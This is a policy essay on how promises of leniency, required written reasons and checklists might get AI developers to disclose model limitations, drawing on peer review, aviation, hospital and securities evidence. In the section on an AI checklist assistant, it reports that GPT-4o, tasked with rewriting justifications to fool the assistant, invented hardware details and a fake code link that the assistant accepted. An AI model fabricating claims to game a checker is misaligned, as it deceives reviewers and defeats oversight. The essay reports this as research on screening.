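*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI reviewers respond to a different disclosure, the use of AI in research. The study took 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, changed only the statement of how the authors had used AI, and had six AI reviewers score the versions. Admitting to AI help with writing, coding or research made no significant difference to any reviewer's scores. All six gave lower average scores when the statement said that AI had done all the work, and three also did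 so when it said that an AI agent had run the research under supervision. In a simulated conference with a single AI reviewer, the statistically significant penalties for using an agent raised the share of accepted papers rejected on a second reading by 8 to 18 percentage points. If limitations work the same way, reviewers may forgive minor ones and punish the serious ones that readers most need to know about.

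To test the promise, researchers could prepare two versions of each paper, one that admits a real limitation and one that leaves it out. They would tell half of the reviewers of each version not to penalise honesty. The penalty for honesty is how much lower the version that admits the limitation scores, and the effect of the promise is the difference in that penalty between reviewers who received the instruction and those who did not.

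Suppose that scores have a standard deviation (σ) of 1.5 points, and that the instruction removes a penalty (δ) of 0.2 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, each of the four groups would need n reviews:

n = 4σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² = 4 × 2.25 × 7.84 / 0.04 = 1,764

A total of about 7,000 reviews is feasible for a conference the size of NeurIPS, whose program chairs already run randomised experiments on reviewing every year. AI reviewers would be much cheaper to test. The AI reviewer prompt in *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) already includes the sentence about rewarding authors, so researchers could run it with and without that sentence. Six AI reviewers could read every version of 150 papers twice for about $420, based on the average cost of 5.8 cents a review that Leysen and colleagues report.

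The second experiment would test whether the promise makes authors more candid. The conference would give all authors the same checklist but show only half of them the promise, and it would instruct every reviewer to honour it. After the decisions, the researchers would ask authors in confidence which limitations they had known about and left out. Direct questions can work: Keserlioglu and colleagues cite a survey in which Lancet authors often admitted important weaknesses that their articles in the medical journal had omitted. The researchers could then estimate the share of known limitations that each author disclosed, which they can't do by counting limitations sections. Authors who remember the promise from earlier years would make the two groups harder to compare, so a new conference would be a better place to try this.

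### Who could make the promise to an AI developer

A conference can promise leniency because it instructs the reviewers who recommend whether to accept a paper. An AI developer faces customers, courts, journalists and competitors, who do not answer to any single organisation. Each body below could promise to waive only the penalties it controls.

| Who makes the promise | Penalty it controls | A promise it could keep |
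|---|---|---|
| Large customer | Loss of the contract | "We will not reject a product for a disclosed fault unless the fault makes it unsuitable for our use" |
| Regulator | Its own fines | "We will not fine a developer for an honest error that it reports and corrects within 30 days" |
| Legislature | What courts may hear and award | "Plaintiffs may not use an admission in a card to prove negligence" |
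| Developer's management | Pay, promotion and dismissal | "No employee will suffer for recording a fault, even if it delays the launch" |
| Publisher of a transparency index | Its own scores | "Naming a fault will never lower a score" |

Nobody can promise on behalf of journalists or the public that admitted limitations will not be punished. Competitors could agree not to quote each other's cards in their advertising, but the agreement would be hard to police and might raise antitrust concerns. Even a government can't easily promise leniency for all its parts. California's attorney general could decline to seek penalties under the state's frontier AI law, but this would not bind Arizona's attorney general or a bereaved family.

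One promise of leniency may not be enough to make disclosure worthwhile. For the hypothetical developer described earlier, disclosing a limitation costs $2 million (C) and withholding it has an expected cost of $1.5 million. Suppose the $2 million consists of $800,000 in lost sales, $500,000 in legal exposure, $300,000 in regulatory fines, and $400,000 in bad publicity and staff time. If the regulator waives its fines, C falls to $1.7 million and the developer still stays silent. If customers responsible for half of the lost sales also promise leniency, C falls to $1.3 million and disclosure becomes worthwhile. With the earlier figures for the cost and benefit of a test, testing would then have an expected gain of $150,000, even if the developer had to disclose whatever it found.

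Management's promise would be the easiest of these to make and among the most useful, because a card's writer can include only the faults that colleagues report. A customer's promise is also simple to make if it goes in the tender documents. The GovAI Coalition could have its member agencies state that they will score vendors on how well they document faults and plan around them, and will treat hiding a known fault as a breach of contract. In other fields, lawmakers have backed promises of leniency by statute, with mixed results.

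### Aviation incident reports

On 1 December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly avoided the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started what is now the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which cannot punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing the reports.

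The FAA also promises not to fine a pilot or suspend a licence over a violation the pilot has reported. The pilot must send the report within ten days, the violation must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. Accidents, crimes and incidents that reveal a lack of competence do not qualify. The FAA can still record a finding that the pilot broke the rules.

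Reports rose from about 400 a month in the early years to several thousand a month, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The growth shows that pilots use the system, but it does not measure how much safer the system has made flying, because reports can rise with more trust, more flights or more mistakes.

In 2001 Denmark's parliament required aviation staff to report safety incidents, protected those who did so from punishment, and made it an offence to reveal who they were. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Because parliament made all three changes at once, the figures do not show how much of the rise came from the protection against punishment, but most of the controllers' earlier incidents must have gone unreported.

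AI laboratories could send similar reports to a technical body that has no power to fine them, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Reports about failed monitoring or escapes from a test environment would help other developers even with the company's name removed. They would help customers less, because customers need to know which product has the fault. Anonymous reporting could therefore supplement cards but not replace them.

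### Hospital errors and apologies

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets American hospitals send specialist organisations the analyses they write to learn from errors, without giving patients' lawyers new evidence. The law generally keeps these analyses confidential and out of court, but patients can still get the underlying facts from their medical records.

By 2019, 59% of the general hospitals in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, worked with one of these organisations, according to the health department's inspector general. Nearly all of those hospitals found the work valuable, though this is their opinion and not a measure of errors prevented. An earlier report by the inspector general examined a sample of patients from 2008, when the scheme was only just starting, and found that hospitals' own reporting systems had captured about 14% of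 the events that harmed these patients. Staff had mostly failed to recognise the missed events as something to report, a problem that a clear definition might have solved but confidentiality and a promise of leniency would not.

Most American states have apology laws, which prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. Most of these laws cover only expressions of sympathy, such as "I'm sorry this happened", and not admissions of fault, such as "I gave you the wrong dose". In most states, a doctor who fully explains a mistake therefore still risks having that explanation used in court.

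Studies disagree on whether laws protecting doctors' apologies reduce litigation. Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu found in 2011 that the laws sped up settlements and reduced payments, most of all for severe injuries. In 2019 Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi used data from a national insurer and found that, for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, the laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment. The laws had no substantial effect for surgeons. One explanation is that an apology alerts patients to errors they would not have noticed, and they still know about those errors even if the apology can't be used in court.

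The same would apply to cards. Even if plaintiffs could not quote a card in court, they could still use it to learn where to look and then demand the test records. A rule against using cards as evidence would therefore reduce a developer's legal exposure less than the developer might hope.

From the early 2000s, the University of Michigan's hospitals investigated errors, told patients what had happened, and offered compensation when they judged that they were at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that the monthly rate of new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and that cases closed faster and cost less. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may explain only part of the drop. Still, the hospitals did not face a surge in claims, even though nobody had promised them leniency.

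### Company forecasts and boilerplate

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour for American companies that publish forecasts, after executives complained that shareholders sued whenever a prediction turned out wrong. Under the Act, a company can defeat a private lawsuit over a forecast if it labelled it as a forecast and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about what might go wrong. It can also win if the shareholders fail to prove that it knew the forecast was false. The protection does not cover statements of present fact, lawsuits by the government, or initial public offerings, so Anthropic could not rely on it for the forecasts in its filing to go public.

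The safe harbour did encourage companies to publish more. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson found in 2001 that technology and pharmaceutical companies issued more forecasts after the Act, especially those at greater risk of lawsuits. But forecasts are often good news that a company wants to share, so this is weak evidence that a safe harbour would get companies to disclose known faults.

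The condition about warnings gave lawyers another reason to list more risks in a company's filings and to reuse wording that had survived a lawsuit. Congress tried to prevent this by stating, when it passed the Act, that boilerplate would not qualify, but judges then had to decide what counts as boilerplate. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), a federal appeals court refused to dismiss a case against a medical company early on because the court could not yet tell whether the warnings had covered the main risks the company knew about. That test comes close to measuring candor, but applying it requires access to internal records, so a company can't be sure in advance that its warnings will pass.

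Companies kept using boilerplate anyway. In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission told them to put generic risks under a separate heading at the end of the risk factors section, and to add a summary if the section was longer than 15 pages.

The RISE Act, a bill Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would extend the idea to AI. It would protect developers from some civil lawsuits over mistakes made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. In return, developers would have to publish a model card and keep it up to date, and they would lose the protection if they acted recklessly. A card written to qualify for immunity might resemble a prospectus, listing every conceivable failure without giving how often each one happens.

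A narrower safe harbour could protect only the specific faults that a card names. If the developer of the software that summarises patient records writes "summaries may contain errors", it would get no protection. If it writes that summaries of records over 20 pages left out an allergy in 36 of 400 tests, nobody could later accuse it of concealing that fault. It would still have no protection for faults it knew about and didn't list. Lawyers would therefore have a reason to ask engineers when each fault occurs and how often.

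### Credible promises and the risk of excusing negligence

The FAA's promise is more credible than NeurIPS's because the FAA controls the penalty and has published the conditions, and a pilot can show that the report arrived on time. A NeurIPS author has to trust an unknown reviewer to follow the instruction not to penalize admitted limitations. An AI developer will want the same kind of assurance as the pilot, including a definition of which faults qualify and a guarantee that a new administration can't withdraw the promise retroactively.

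Critics object that leniency shields negligence, because a company could release a dangerous product, describe the danger on page 180 of its card and escape the consequences. They are right if the promise covers the harm as well as the admission. Suppose a fault would cost $5 million to repair and would cause injuries leading to $8 million in compensation. A developer that has to pay the compensation will repair the fault. If disclosing the fault freed the developer from paying, it would save $5 million by disclosing the fault instead of repairing it.

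The objection is much weaker when the promise covers only admitting the fault. In the same example, a developer that can disclose without a fine but still owes $8 million to injured people has a strong reason to repair the product. The Michigan hospitals combined openness with compensation in this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly waives the punitive part of the fine for companies that find their own violations, report them within 21 days and correct them, normally within 60 days. It can still recover whatever the companies saved by breaking the rules.

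A promise of leniency to AI developers could exclude the worst cases, such as deliberate violations, faults that the developer has reported before and not repaired, and faults disclosed only after someone was hurt. These exclusions can discourage disclosure, because a developer that is unsure whether its fault qualifies for leniency will consult a lawyer and may say nothing. Severe faults are the most likely to be excluded, so leniency will probably lead developers to disclose many moderate limitations but few of the most serious ones.

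## Requiring a written reason for each answer

A promise of leniency makes limitations less risky to admit, but only if developers believe the promise. Requiring a written reason for each answer relies less on trust because staying silent about limitations becomes harder.

Suppose a card template includes the question "Did you test the model in Polish?" A developer that can answer with a bare "no" discloses very little. If it also has to explain the "no", it must write something like "We had no testers who read Polish." Giving the true reason takes little effort. Inventing a false one takes more, because it has to fit what colleagues, customers and other documents show, although language models have made plausible excuses much easier to write. Unlike a blank space, a written reason is a claim that can be false, and an auditor can later compare it with staff records.

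In the earlier invented example, disclosing a limitation cost $2 million, and withholding it had an expected cost of $1.5 million (a 5% chance of losing $30 million). Suppose that requiring a written reason raises the chance of exposure to 6%, because auditors have something to check, and raises the loss to $35 million, because a false reason looks worse than a blank. Withholding now has an expected cost of $2.1 million, so the developer discloses. If nobody checks the reasons, the chance of exposure and the loss stay the same, and the developer does better by writing something vague.

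The rule also discourages deliberate ignorance, because a developer that must explain each missing test can't skip one without comment.

### From optional to required at NeurIPS

When the NeurIPS checklist began in 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues made justifying an answer optional and noted that authors could, "without much additional work", mark some questions "n/a". In 2022 NeurIPS still called justifications optional, but it accepted a "no" only "provided a proper justification is given". For example, an author could explain that error bars were left out because computing them would take too many resources. For 2023, NeurIPS moved the checklist from the paper to the submission website. By 2024 authors had to justify every answer, according to *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024).

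In its 2026 checklist template, NeurIPS asks authors to give a reason of one or two sentences for each answer, including "not applicable". The conference rejects papers without a checklist before review, but the template's instructions set no penalty for a missing reason. NeurIPS now publishes the final checklist with each accepted paper, so any reader can compare the reasons with the paper. In 2021 it only encouraged authors to include the checklist. Its guidance is inconsistent, though. In April 2026 it still told authors, on the guidelines page of its website, that they could "optionally" write a justification.

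The current question about limitations is "Does the paper discuss the limitations of the work performed by the authors?" An author makes a different claim with each answer.

| Answer | What the author claims | What the justification should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The paper discusses its limitations | The section where the reader can find them |
| No | The paper has limitations but does not discuss them | Why it leaves them out |
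| Not applicable | The paper has no limitations | Why it has none |

"Not applicable" is therefore the hardest answer to justify, since almost no research is free of limitations. An author could choose it by mistake, because the template's general instructions also use "N/A" for unavailable information. "Yes" is the easiest to justify, because an author who knows of ten limitations and discusses only the most trivial one can truthfully give that answer and cite the section. A question for model cards would have to be stricter, such as "Does this card include every failure that testers rated serious?"

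### What authors write when a "no" needs a reason

Many authors give little or no reason even when a checklist requires one. ACL Rolling Review tells authors who answer "no" on its checklist to justify the answer. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined the checklists of 3,214 papers from EMNLP 2025, a natural language processing conference that published the checklists of all accepted papers. In the main track, 2,074 "no" answers required a reason. Authors left 213 of these reasons blank and wrote ten words or fewer for another 721, so about 45% were missing or brief.

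Length is a crude test of quality. One of the study's example explanations, that the authors used artifacts "with their original license", would fail because it is only eight words long, while a long, evasive answer would pass. The blanks are firmer evidence, and they make up about one in ten of the required reasons.

Authors were more willing to explain some answers than others. Among those who answered "no" when asked whether they had discussed the potential risks of their work, 17.1% gave no reason, compared with 3.1% for a question about their use of AI assistants. Explaining why a paper ignores its risks is much harder than writing that an AI tool only corrected the grammar.

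A "yes" can be just as uninformative. Jinnath and Zhao found papers whose checklists cited the limitations section for a discussion of risks, although that section sometimes covered only technical details. A reviewer would have to look up the reference to notice this, and one checklist contained more than 40 references to fewer than five sections.

Authors comply far better with rules that organisers can enforce at a glance. For example, *What Limits Us?* reports that only 0.6% of papers lacked the compulsory limitations section. By contrast, judging a written reason takes time and some knowledge of the work.

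### The AI checklist assistant

Goldberg and colleagues tested whether an AI model could do some of that judging. Before the NeurIPS 2024 deadline, they offered authors an assistant built on GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model. For each of the 15 checklist questions, the model received the author's answer, the justification and the paper's text. It returned written feedback and a verdict of "no significant concerns" or "needs improvement". Only the authors saw the results, so the assistant did not affect acceptance.

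The researchers recruited volunteers through a blog post. Of the 539 people who registered, many never submitted a paper. The assistant received 234 submissions, which covered 184 different papers because some authors used it more than once. It recommended that every author improve at least eight of the 15 answers.

Authors returned 78 surveys after using the assistant. About 70% of respondents found it useful, and about 70% planned to change their paper or checklist. They were significantly less enthusiastic than before they tried it. Authors described problems in 52 survey responses, citing inaccuracy in 20 and excessive strictness in 14. In one case the assistant treated a thought experiment as a real one and asked for details of the set-up.

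Most of the changes affected the checklist more clearly than the research. Of the 35 respondents who described their plans, 14 said they would improve their justifications, six said they would add details of experiments, data or computing, and at most two said they would improve their discussion of limitations. Goldberg and colleagues could compare an author's first and second submissions of the same paper in 40 cases.

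| Change between the two submissions | Pairs of submissions, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| At least one answer changed | 22 |
| At least one justification changed | 39 |
| More than six justifications changed | 35 |

More than half of the revised justifications at least doubled in length. The longer text may have been more informative, but the study had no comparison group, and authors may have revised their checklists as the deadline approached anyway. Even if the assistant caused the changes, the longer justifications were not necessarily more candid.

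The researchers then tested whether authors could fool the assistant. They gave another model, GPT-4o, the authors' justifications and the assistant's feedback and told it to rewrite the justifications without changing the papers. It had three attempts at each. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions.

GPT-4o invented details in some of the rewritten justifications. It described computer hardware that neither the paper nor the original justification mentioned, and made up a placeholder web address for the paper's code. The assistant gave these answers full marks. It did not open links, so it could not have detected that the code was missing, but it had the paper's text and still accepted the hardware claim.

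Both models are old. A current one could follow the link and would probably notice more contradictions, but it still could not confirm which computers the authors used without seeing their records. A regulator that used AI to screen developers' justifications would face the same problem, because most facts about how a company tested its model are in the company's files. Screening can find blank, vague or contradictory reasons, but finding false ones requires a person or program with access to those files.

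### Ready-made sentences

Organisers can also undermine a requirement to give reasons by supplying the answer. In 2024, ICML, another leading machine-learning conference, required authors to include a statement about the wider impact of their work. Its template offered a sentence that authors could copy word for word if they had nothing particular to discuss. Authors who used it acknowledged many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here." ICML encouraged authors to consider whether their work needed a fuller statement.

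The stock sentence saves time for a mathematician whose theorem has no obvious use. But authors submit the same text whether they thought carefully and found nothing or didn't think at all, so a reader learns nothing from it. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often authors use it, although it would be easy to search ICML's published papers for the fixed wording. Lack of space can't explain its use in the latest papers, since the conference didn't count the impact statement toward the page limit in 2026.

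Authors who aren't given a template can write empty statements. In 2020, NeurIPS required a statement of broader impact. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) reports that the average statement was 169 words long. The shortest was "Not applicable".

Ethics statements were optional at the music technology conference ISMIR in 2024, and *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) found that 37 of 133 papers (28%) included one. Of those 37 statements, 29 discussed possible ethical implications. NIME, another music technology conference, requires a statement, and 49 of 50 AI-related papers from 2024 and 2025 had one. Many were a single paragraph that followed the wording of the conference's guidelines, and few went much beyond funding and recruitment.

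The two conferences attract different kinds of research, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. NIME also asks authors about funding, conflicts of interest and consent, but not about harm to musicians or listeners, and authors mostly addressed what they were asked about. Similarly, developers will give general answers if a card template asks for "reasons for any gaps in testing", but they will at least address Polish if the template asks about it.

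### Comply or explain

Companies listed on the London stock market have had to give reasons of this kind since the 1990s. Britain's corporate governance code recommends, for example, that different people serve as chair and chief executive. A company can depart from a recommendation if it explains why, and its shareholders decide whether the explanation is good enough. This approach, called "comply or explain", later spread across the European Union.

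The explanations have often been poor. In 2009 the consultancy RiskMetrics led a study for the European Commission of listed companies in 18 member states. Companies did not adequately explain more than 60% of their departures from recommendations. Some gave no reason, and others gave only a general or limited one.

Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud found a similar pattern among 245 British companies between 1998 and 2004. More companies complied over time, but those that did not comply often gave standard explanations. In related research, Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code performed better than the rest, including those that complied in full. This does not show that explaining improves a business, because well-run companies may write better explanations. It does suggest that investors can learn more from a specific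 reason than from a record of compliance alone.

Shareholders could object but had little reason to. An investor who owns a small part of hundreds of companies gains almost nothing by challenging one weak paragraph. All but the largest customers of an AI developer are in much the same position.

In 2014 the European Commission recommended that a company departing from a corporate governance code explain how it departed, why, and how it made the decision. If the departure is temporary, the company should say when it will comply. If it has done something else instead, it should explain how that serves the same purpose. The same points apply easily to a test missing from a model card.

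In AI documentation, comply or explain also risks encouraging developers to do the minimum needed to answer "yes", since explaining a "no" is a nuisance. A developer could run its model on 20 Polish records and report that it had tested Polish. Requiring reasons only for "no" would reward this, so developers should also have to support a "yes" by stating how many cases they ran and what they found.

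### Reasons under the EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers to justify their judgements about risk. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a "Model Report" on each of their most capable models. The reports cover "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model.

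In the report, the developer must explain why it considers these risks acceptable and what safety margin it has allowed. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold, and how it decided to proceed, including any part outsiders played.

The demand for conditions is the most useful of these because it makes clear when the justification no longer holds. Suppose a developer writes that its model is safe to release as long as it scores below 40% on a certain virology test. If an updated version scores 45%, the AI Office can ask for a new justification without having to prove that the old one was dishonest.

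Developers also need a reason if they use no independent outside evaluators. One reason the code accepts is that the developer searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. Anyone can check whether there was such a call, so this reason is much harder to fake than a statement that outside testing was "not feasible".

The code has two weaknesses as a way to get developers to disclose limitations. Developers don't have to justify ignoring a model's tendency to omit drug allergies, because that is not a systemic risk. Developers also send their Model Reports to the AI Office, while the public gets only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office can follow up a weak reason with questions and, since August 2026, with fines, but customers cannot see whether it has done so.

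No complete Model Report appears to be public yet, so outsiders can judge only the reasons developers publish elsewhere, such as these three from the launches and cards described earlier. The first two predate the code.

| Decision | Published reason | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI issued no card for GPT-4.1 | It was "not a frontier model" | Very little, because OpenAI decides what counts as frontier |
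| Google did not repeat most dangerous-capability tests on the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its alert thresholds were low enough for the March results to cover models developed before the next round of tests | Compare the March results with the thresholds, and look for the next round |
| Anthropic called an influence-campaign test of Mythos 5.1 "inconclusive" | The test appeared saturated, and its targets were simulated people | Ask for a harder test, or one with real people, in the next card |

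Google and Anthropic each gave a reason that critics can dispute. For example, a critic could accept that Google's thresholds were cautious but still argue that the model had changed too much since March. With OpenAI's reason, a critic can only argue about what a word means.

### Two reasons for not testing a language

Suppose that the developer of the software that summarises patient records has customers in Poland but has not tested the software on Polish records. Its card template asks whether it has, and why not. The developer could give this weak justification:

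"No. Polish was outside the scope of this evaluation. Performance may vary across languages."

The first sentence of the reason only repeats that the developer did not run the test. The second is boilerplate. A reviewer can show this by replacing "Polish" with "Swahili", or the product with a competitor's, and seeing that the justification still fits.

A strong justification might read:

"No, because we had no clinician who reads Polish to grade the summaries. Polish records make up 2% of those our customers process. In Czech, a related language, the summaries left out a drug allergy in 60 of 400 long records (15%), compared with 36 of 400 (9%) in English. Customers should check allergies in Polish records by hand. We will publish Polish results by 30 June or switch the feature off for Polish."

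| Feature | Weak version | Strong version | How a reviewer can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | "Outside the scope" | No qualified grader | Lists of staff and contractors before launch |
| Size of the gap | Missing | 2% of records | Usage logs |
| Evidence about the likely result | "May vary" | 15% omissions in Czech | Rerun the Czech test |
| Advice to customers | Missing | Check allergies by hand | Look for the same warning in the product |
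| Deadline | Missing | 30 June | Read the next card |

A Polish hospital can act on the strong version at once, even though it doesn't prove that the software fails in Polish, because Czech may be a poor guide to Polish. The developer has also taken a risk by writing it, since it could be wrong on five separate points.

A language model could invent the strong version in seconds, including a Czech test that never took place. The reviewer should ask for the Czech results and search the developer's test log for Polish. If the reviewer finds that engineers tried 50 Polish records in March, saw bad results and stopped, the answer "no" is false, and the developer has concealed a known limitation by presenting it as untested.

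### When the rule raises candour

Checking takes time, so the number of questions matters. Suppose a card contains 60 written reasons and an auditor examines six at random. If 12 of the 60 are false, the auditor has about a 75% chance of finding at least one. If only one is false, the chance is 10%. Random checks are therefore likely to catch a developer that routinely invents reasons but likely to miss one that hides a single serious limitation. The auditor would do better to start with the answers that could matter most to users, and a template with 15 well-chosen questions would be easier to check than one with 60.

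In a 1999 review of psychological experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully when they know in advance that they will have to justify a decision to an audience whose views they don't know. People who learn this only after deciding tend to defend what they have already done. A developer first asked for its reasons in the week before launch will therefore mostly write excuses. It should have to give its reasons while it is planning its tests, when writing "we have no Polish graders" can still lead it to hire one.

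Whoever reads the reasons also needs to keep some power over the writer. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) followed papers that ICLR reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns and that were later rejected or withdrawn. Of 446 later versions, 217 showed no change related to the concern, 153 changed mainly the wording, and only 76 (17%) changed the methods or procedures in question. In 25 cases that the researchers read more closely, authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection.

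These figures may understate the effect of the flags, because the researchers could not count projects that authors abandoned in response. Most of the papers would also have been nearly finished when reviewers saw them, so the methods would have been hard to change. Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when they resubmit. A similar rule could require an AI developer to reprint each unfulfilled promise from its last card and report what happened to it. If the Polish results were due on 30 June, the July card would have to include them or explain why they were missing.

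Requiring a written reason works better alongside a promise of leniency, which makes it less risky to answer "no" honestly. Without that promise, the developer's lawyers will prefer reasons that are almost impossible to disprove, such as "outside the scope of this evaluation." A customer could treat any reason that would fit another product as a blank answer, and return the card for a new one before signing the contract.

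## Choosing between checklists, templates and open questions

The format of a question partly determines whether a developer can get away with a vague reason. A checklist allows only a few fixed answers. A template supplies headings, and the developer decides what to write under them. An open question allows an answer of any kind and length.

Suppose again that a developer knows its software leaves a drug allergy out of 9% of its summaries of long patient records.

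| Format | Example | A candid answer | An evasive answer that still fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | "Did you test records over 20 pages?" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Template | A heading, "Limitations" | "In records over 20 pages, the summary left out an allergy in 36 of 400 tests" | "Summaries may contain errors" |
| Open question | "What should a hospital know about this software?" | The same finding, with advice to check allergies by hand | A paragraph about how much time doctors save |

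Both developers answer the checklist item with the same word. The checklist still helps a developer that forgot about long records, and anyone can see when an item has no answer. But it covers only the faults that its designer thought of. A template heading gets the developer to write something but doesn't set a minimum level of detail. An open question can bring out a fault that nobody expected, but it also makes it easy to change the subject. For example, vendors answered the GovAI FactSheet's question about performance by writing about saving time.

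### Two checklists for animal research

The best evidence on whether checklists change what authors disclose comes from biology. The 2010 ARRIVE guidelines list what a paper on animal experiments should report, including how the animals were housed and why the researchers used that number of them. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) tested an ARRIVE checklist at PLOS ONE, a large online journal.

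Between March and June 2015, researchers randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts either to normal handling or to a request that the authors complete the checklist and give the page where the manuscript covered each item. Authors, editors and peer reviewers did not know about the trial. Trained assessors then scored the 672 papers that the journal accepted, without knowing which group each paper was in.

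No paper in either group reported all the relevant items. The median paper reported 39.5% of them in the checklist group and 36.8% in the other. Only one of the 38 items improved significantly. That item, details of the animals' care such as food and lighting, appeared in 74.1% of papers in the checklist group and 52.1% in the other.

Those details are not embarrassing, so researchers who left them out had probably forgotten them. By contrast, about 19% of papers in both groups reported blinded assessment, in which the person measuring the results does not know which animals received the treatment. Researchers who skipped that precaution have a reason not to mention it. The checklist may also have prompted some more awkward disclosures, since statements about whether the researchers had assigned animals at random rose from 29.1% to 41.5%. Hair and colleagues did not test that difference for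 significance.

The Nature journals had more success. From May 2013 they required authors in the life sciences to complete a checklist while revising a paper. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared papers submitted before and after the change with papers on similar subjects in other journals. A colleague blacked out the dates and journal names before assessors scored 443 papers from the Nature journals and 436 from the other journals.

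The main measure was the share of animal studies that covered four items: random assignment, blinding, how sample size was calculated, and any animals left out of the analysis. In the Nature journals, this share rose from none of 203 papers to 31 of 189 (16.4%). In the other journals, it was one of 164 before the change and one of 189 after.

Authors could satisfy the checklist items on randomisation, blinding and sample size by stating that they had not taken the precaution, and most of those who complied did it that way. The share of Nature papers that addressed blinding rose from about 6% to 63%. Of the 115 papers that addressed it after the change, 42 reported blinding and 73 stated that the researchers had not used it. Readers of model and system cards need similar statements that plainly admit when a safeguard or test is missing.

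| | PLOS ONE | Nature journals |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial | Before and after, with papers from other journals for comparison |
| When authors completed the checklist | At submission | During revision |
| Follow-up | One reminder; nobody compared the checklist with the manuscript | Editors worked with authors to get it completed |
| Papers covering all four key items | 3 of 332 with the checklist, 5 of 340 without | 31 of 189 after the change, 0 of 203 before |

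Hair and colleagues also counted papers that covered the same four items and found no improvement, so different measures of success do not explain the different results. Follow-up is a more likely explanation. PLOS ONE let manuscripts through even if their authors ignored the request, and it accepted 31 such papers. The Nature journals asked after the editors were already interested in the paper. By then, an author can admit that a study was not blinded with less risk, and has more reason to avoid annoying the editor.

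The study designs may also explain part of the gap. The Nature journals did not assign papers at random, and their editors and reviewers may have begun to pay more attention to these items at the same time. Software scoring supports the finding that reporting improved at Nature, though it has the same weakness. *The Rigor and Transparency Index Quality Metric* found that Nature's average score rose by nearly two points over a few years. *PNAS*, another leading journal, had published calls for more rigour, but its score rose only from 3.33 in 2015 to 3.42 in 2019.

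Even at *Nature*, putting an item on the checklist did not guarantee that authors would report it. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* compared *Nature* with *Cell* and found no significant change at either journal in how often authors stated the sex of their animals.

A completed checklist can also be wrong. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018), in *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, compared the checklists submitted for clinical trials with the published papers and found that they agreed for only one of six studies. Checking takes staff time, and even requesting a checklist without checking it raised the median time a manuscript spent in PLOS ONE's editorial office from six days to nine.

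### From free text to ticked boxes in machine learning

In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to answer an open question in a broader impact statement, and some wrote almost nothing. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analysed a sample of the statements and found that authors varied in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they expressed. *REAL ML* later drew on that analysis for its list of common types of limitation. A card's designer could similarly ask an open question in the first year and turn the best answers into a list for the second.

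When NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021, Beygelzimer and colleagues explained that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom over where to discuss it. The conference put the checklist in the file authors use to format their papers, so that they would see the questions while writing. It also let them discuss harms to society anywhere in the paper, and raised the page limit from eight to nine to make room.

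The change replaced a request for content with a question about whether the content exists. An author could now answer "no", which a reader can at least see. Nobody appears to have compared what authors admitted under the two formats.

An earlier checklist in natural language processing shows how useful such answers are. It had 17 or 18 items, depending on the conference, such as whether the paper linked to its code. Authors had to answer every item, but their papers did not have to include the information. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 anonymous responses from four conferences in 2020 and 2021.

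Eight of ten items were more common in authors' own reports than in 50 papers from 2018 that other researchers had checked by hand. Some or all of this rise may come from comparing authors' claims with researchers' checks. At NeurIPS in 2019, for example, 38.8% of authors claimed to have supplied code, but reviewers found it for only 27.7% of submissions. Authors' answers then barely changed from one conference to the next, so any improvement had probably stalled.

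Papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted, but those with "yes" for every item did worse than the trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these papers' authors ticked every box without checking. A system card on which the model passes every test might warrant closer checking for the same reason.

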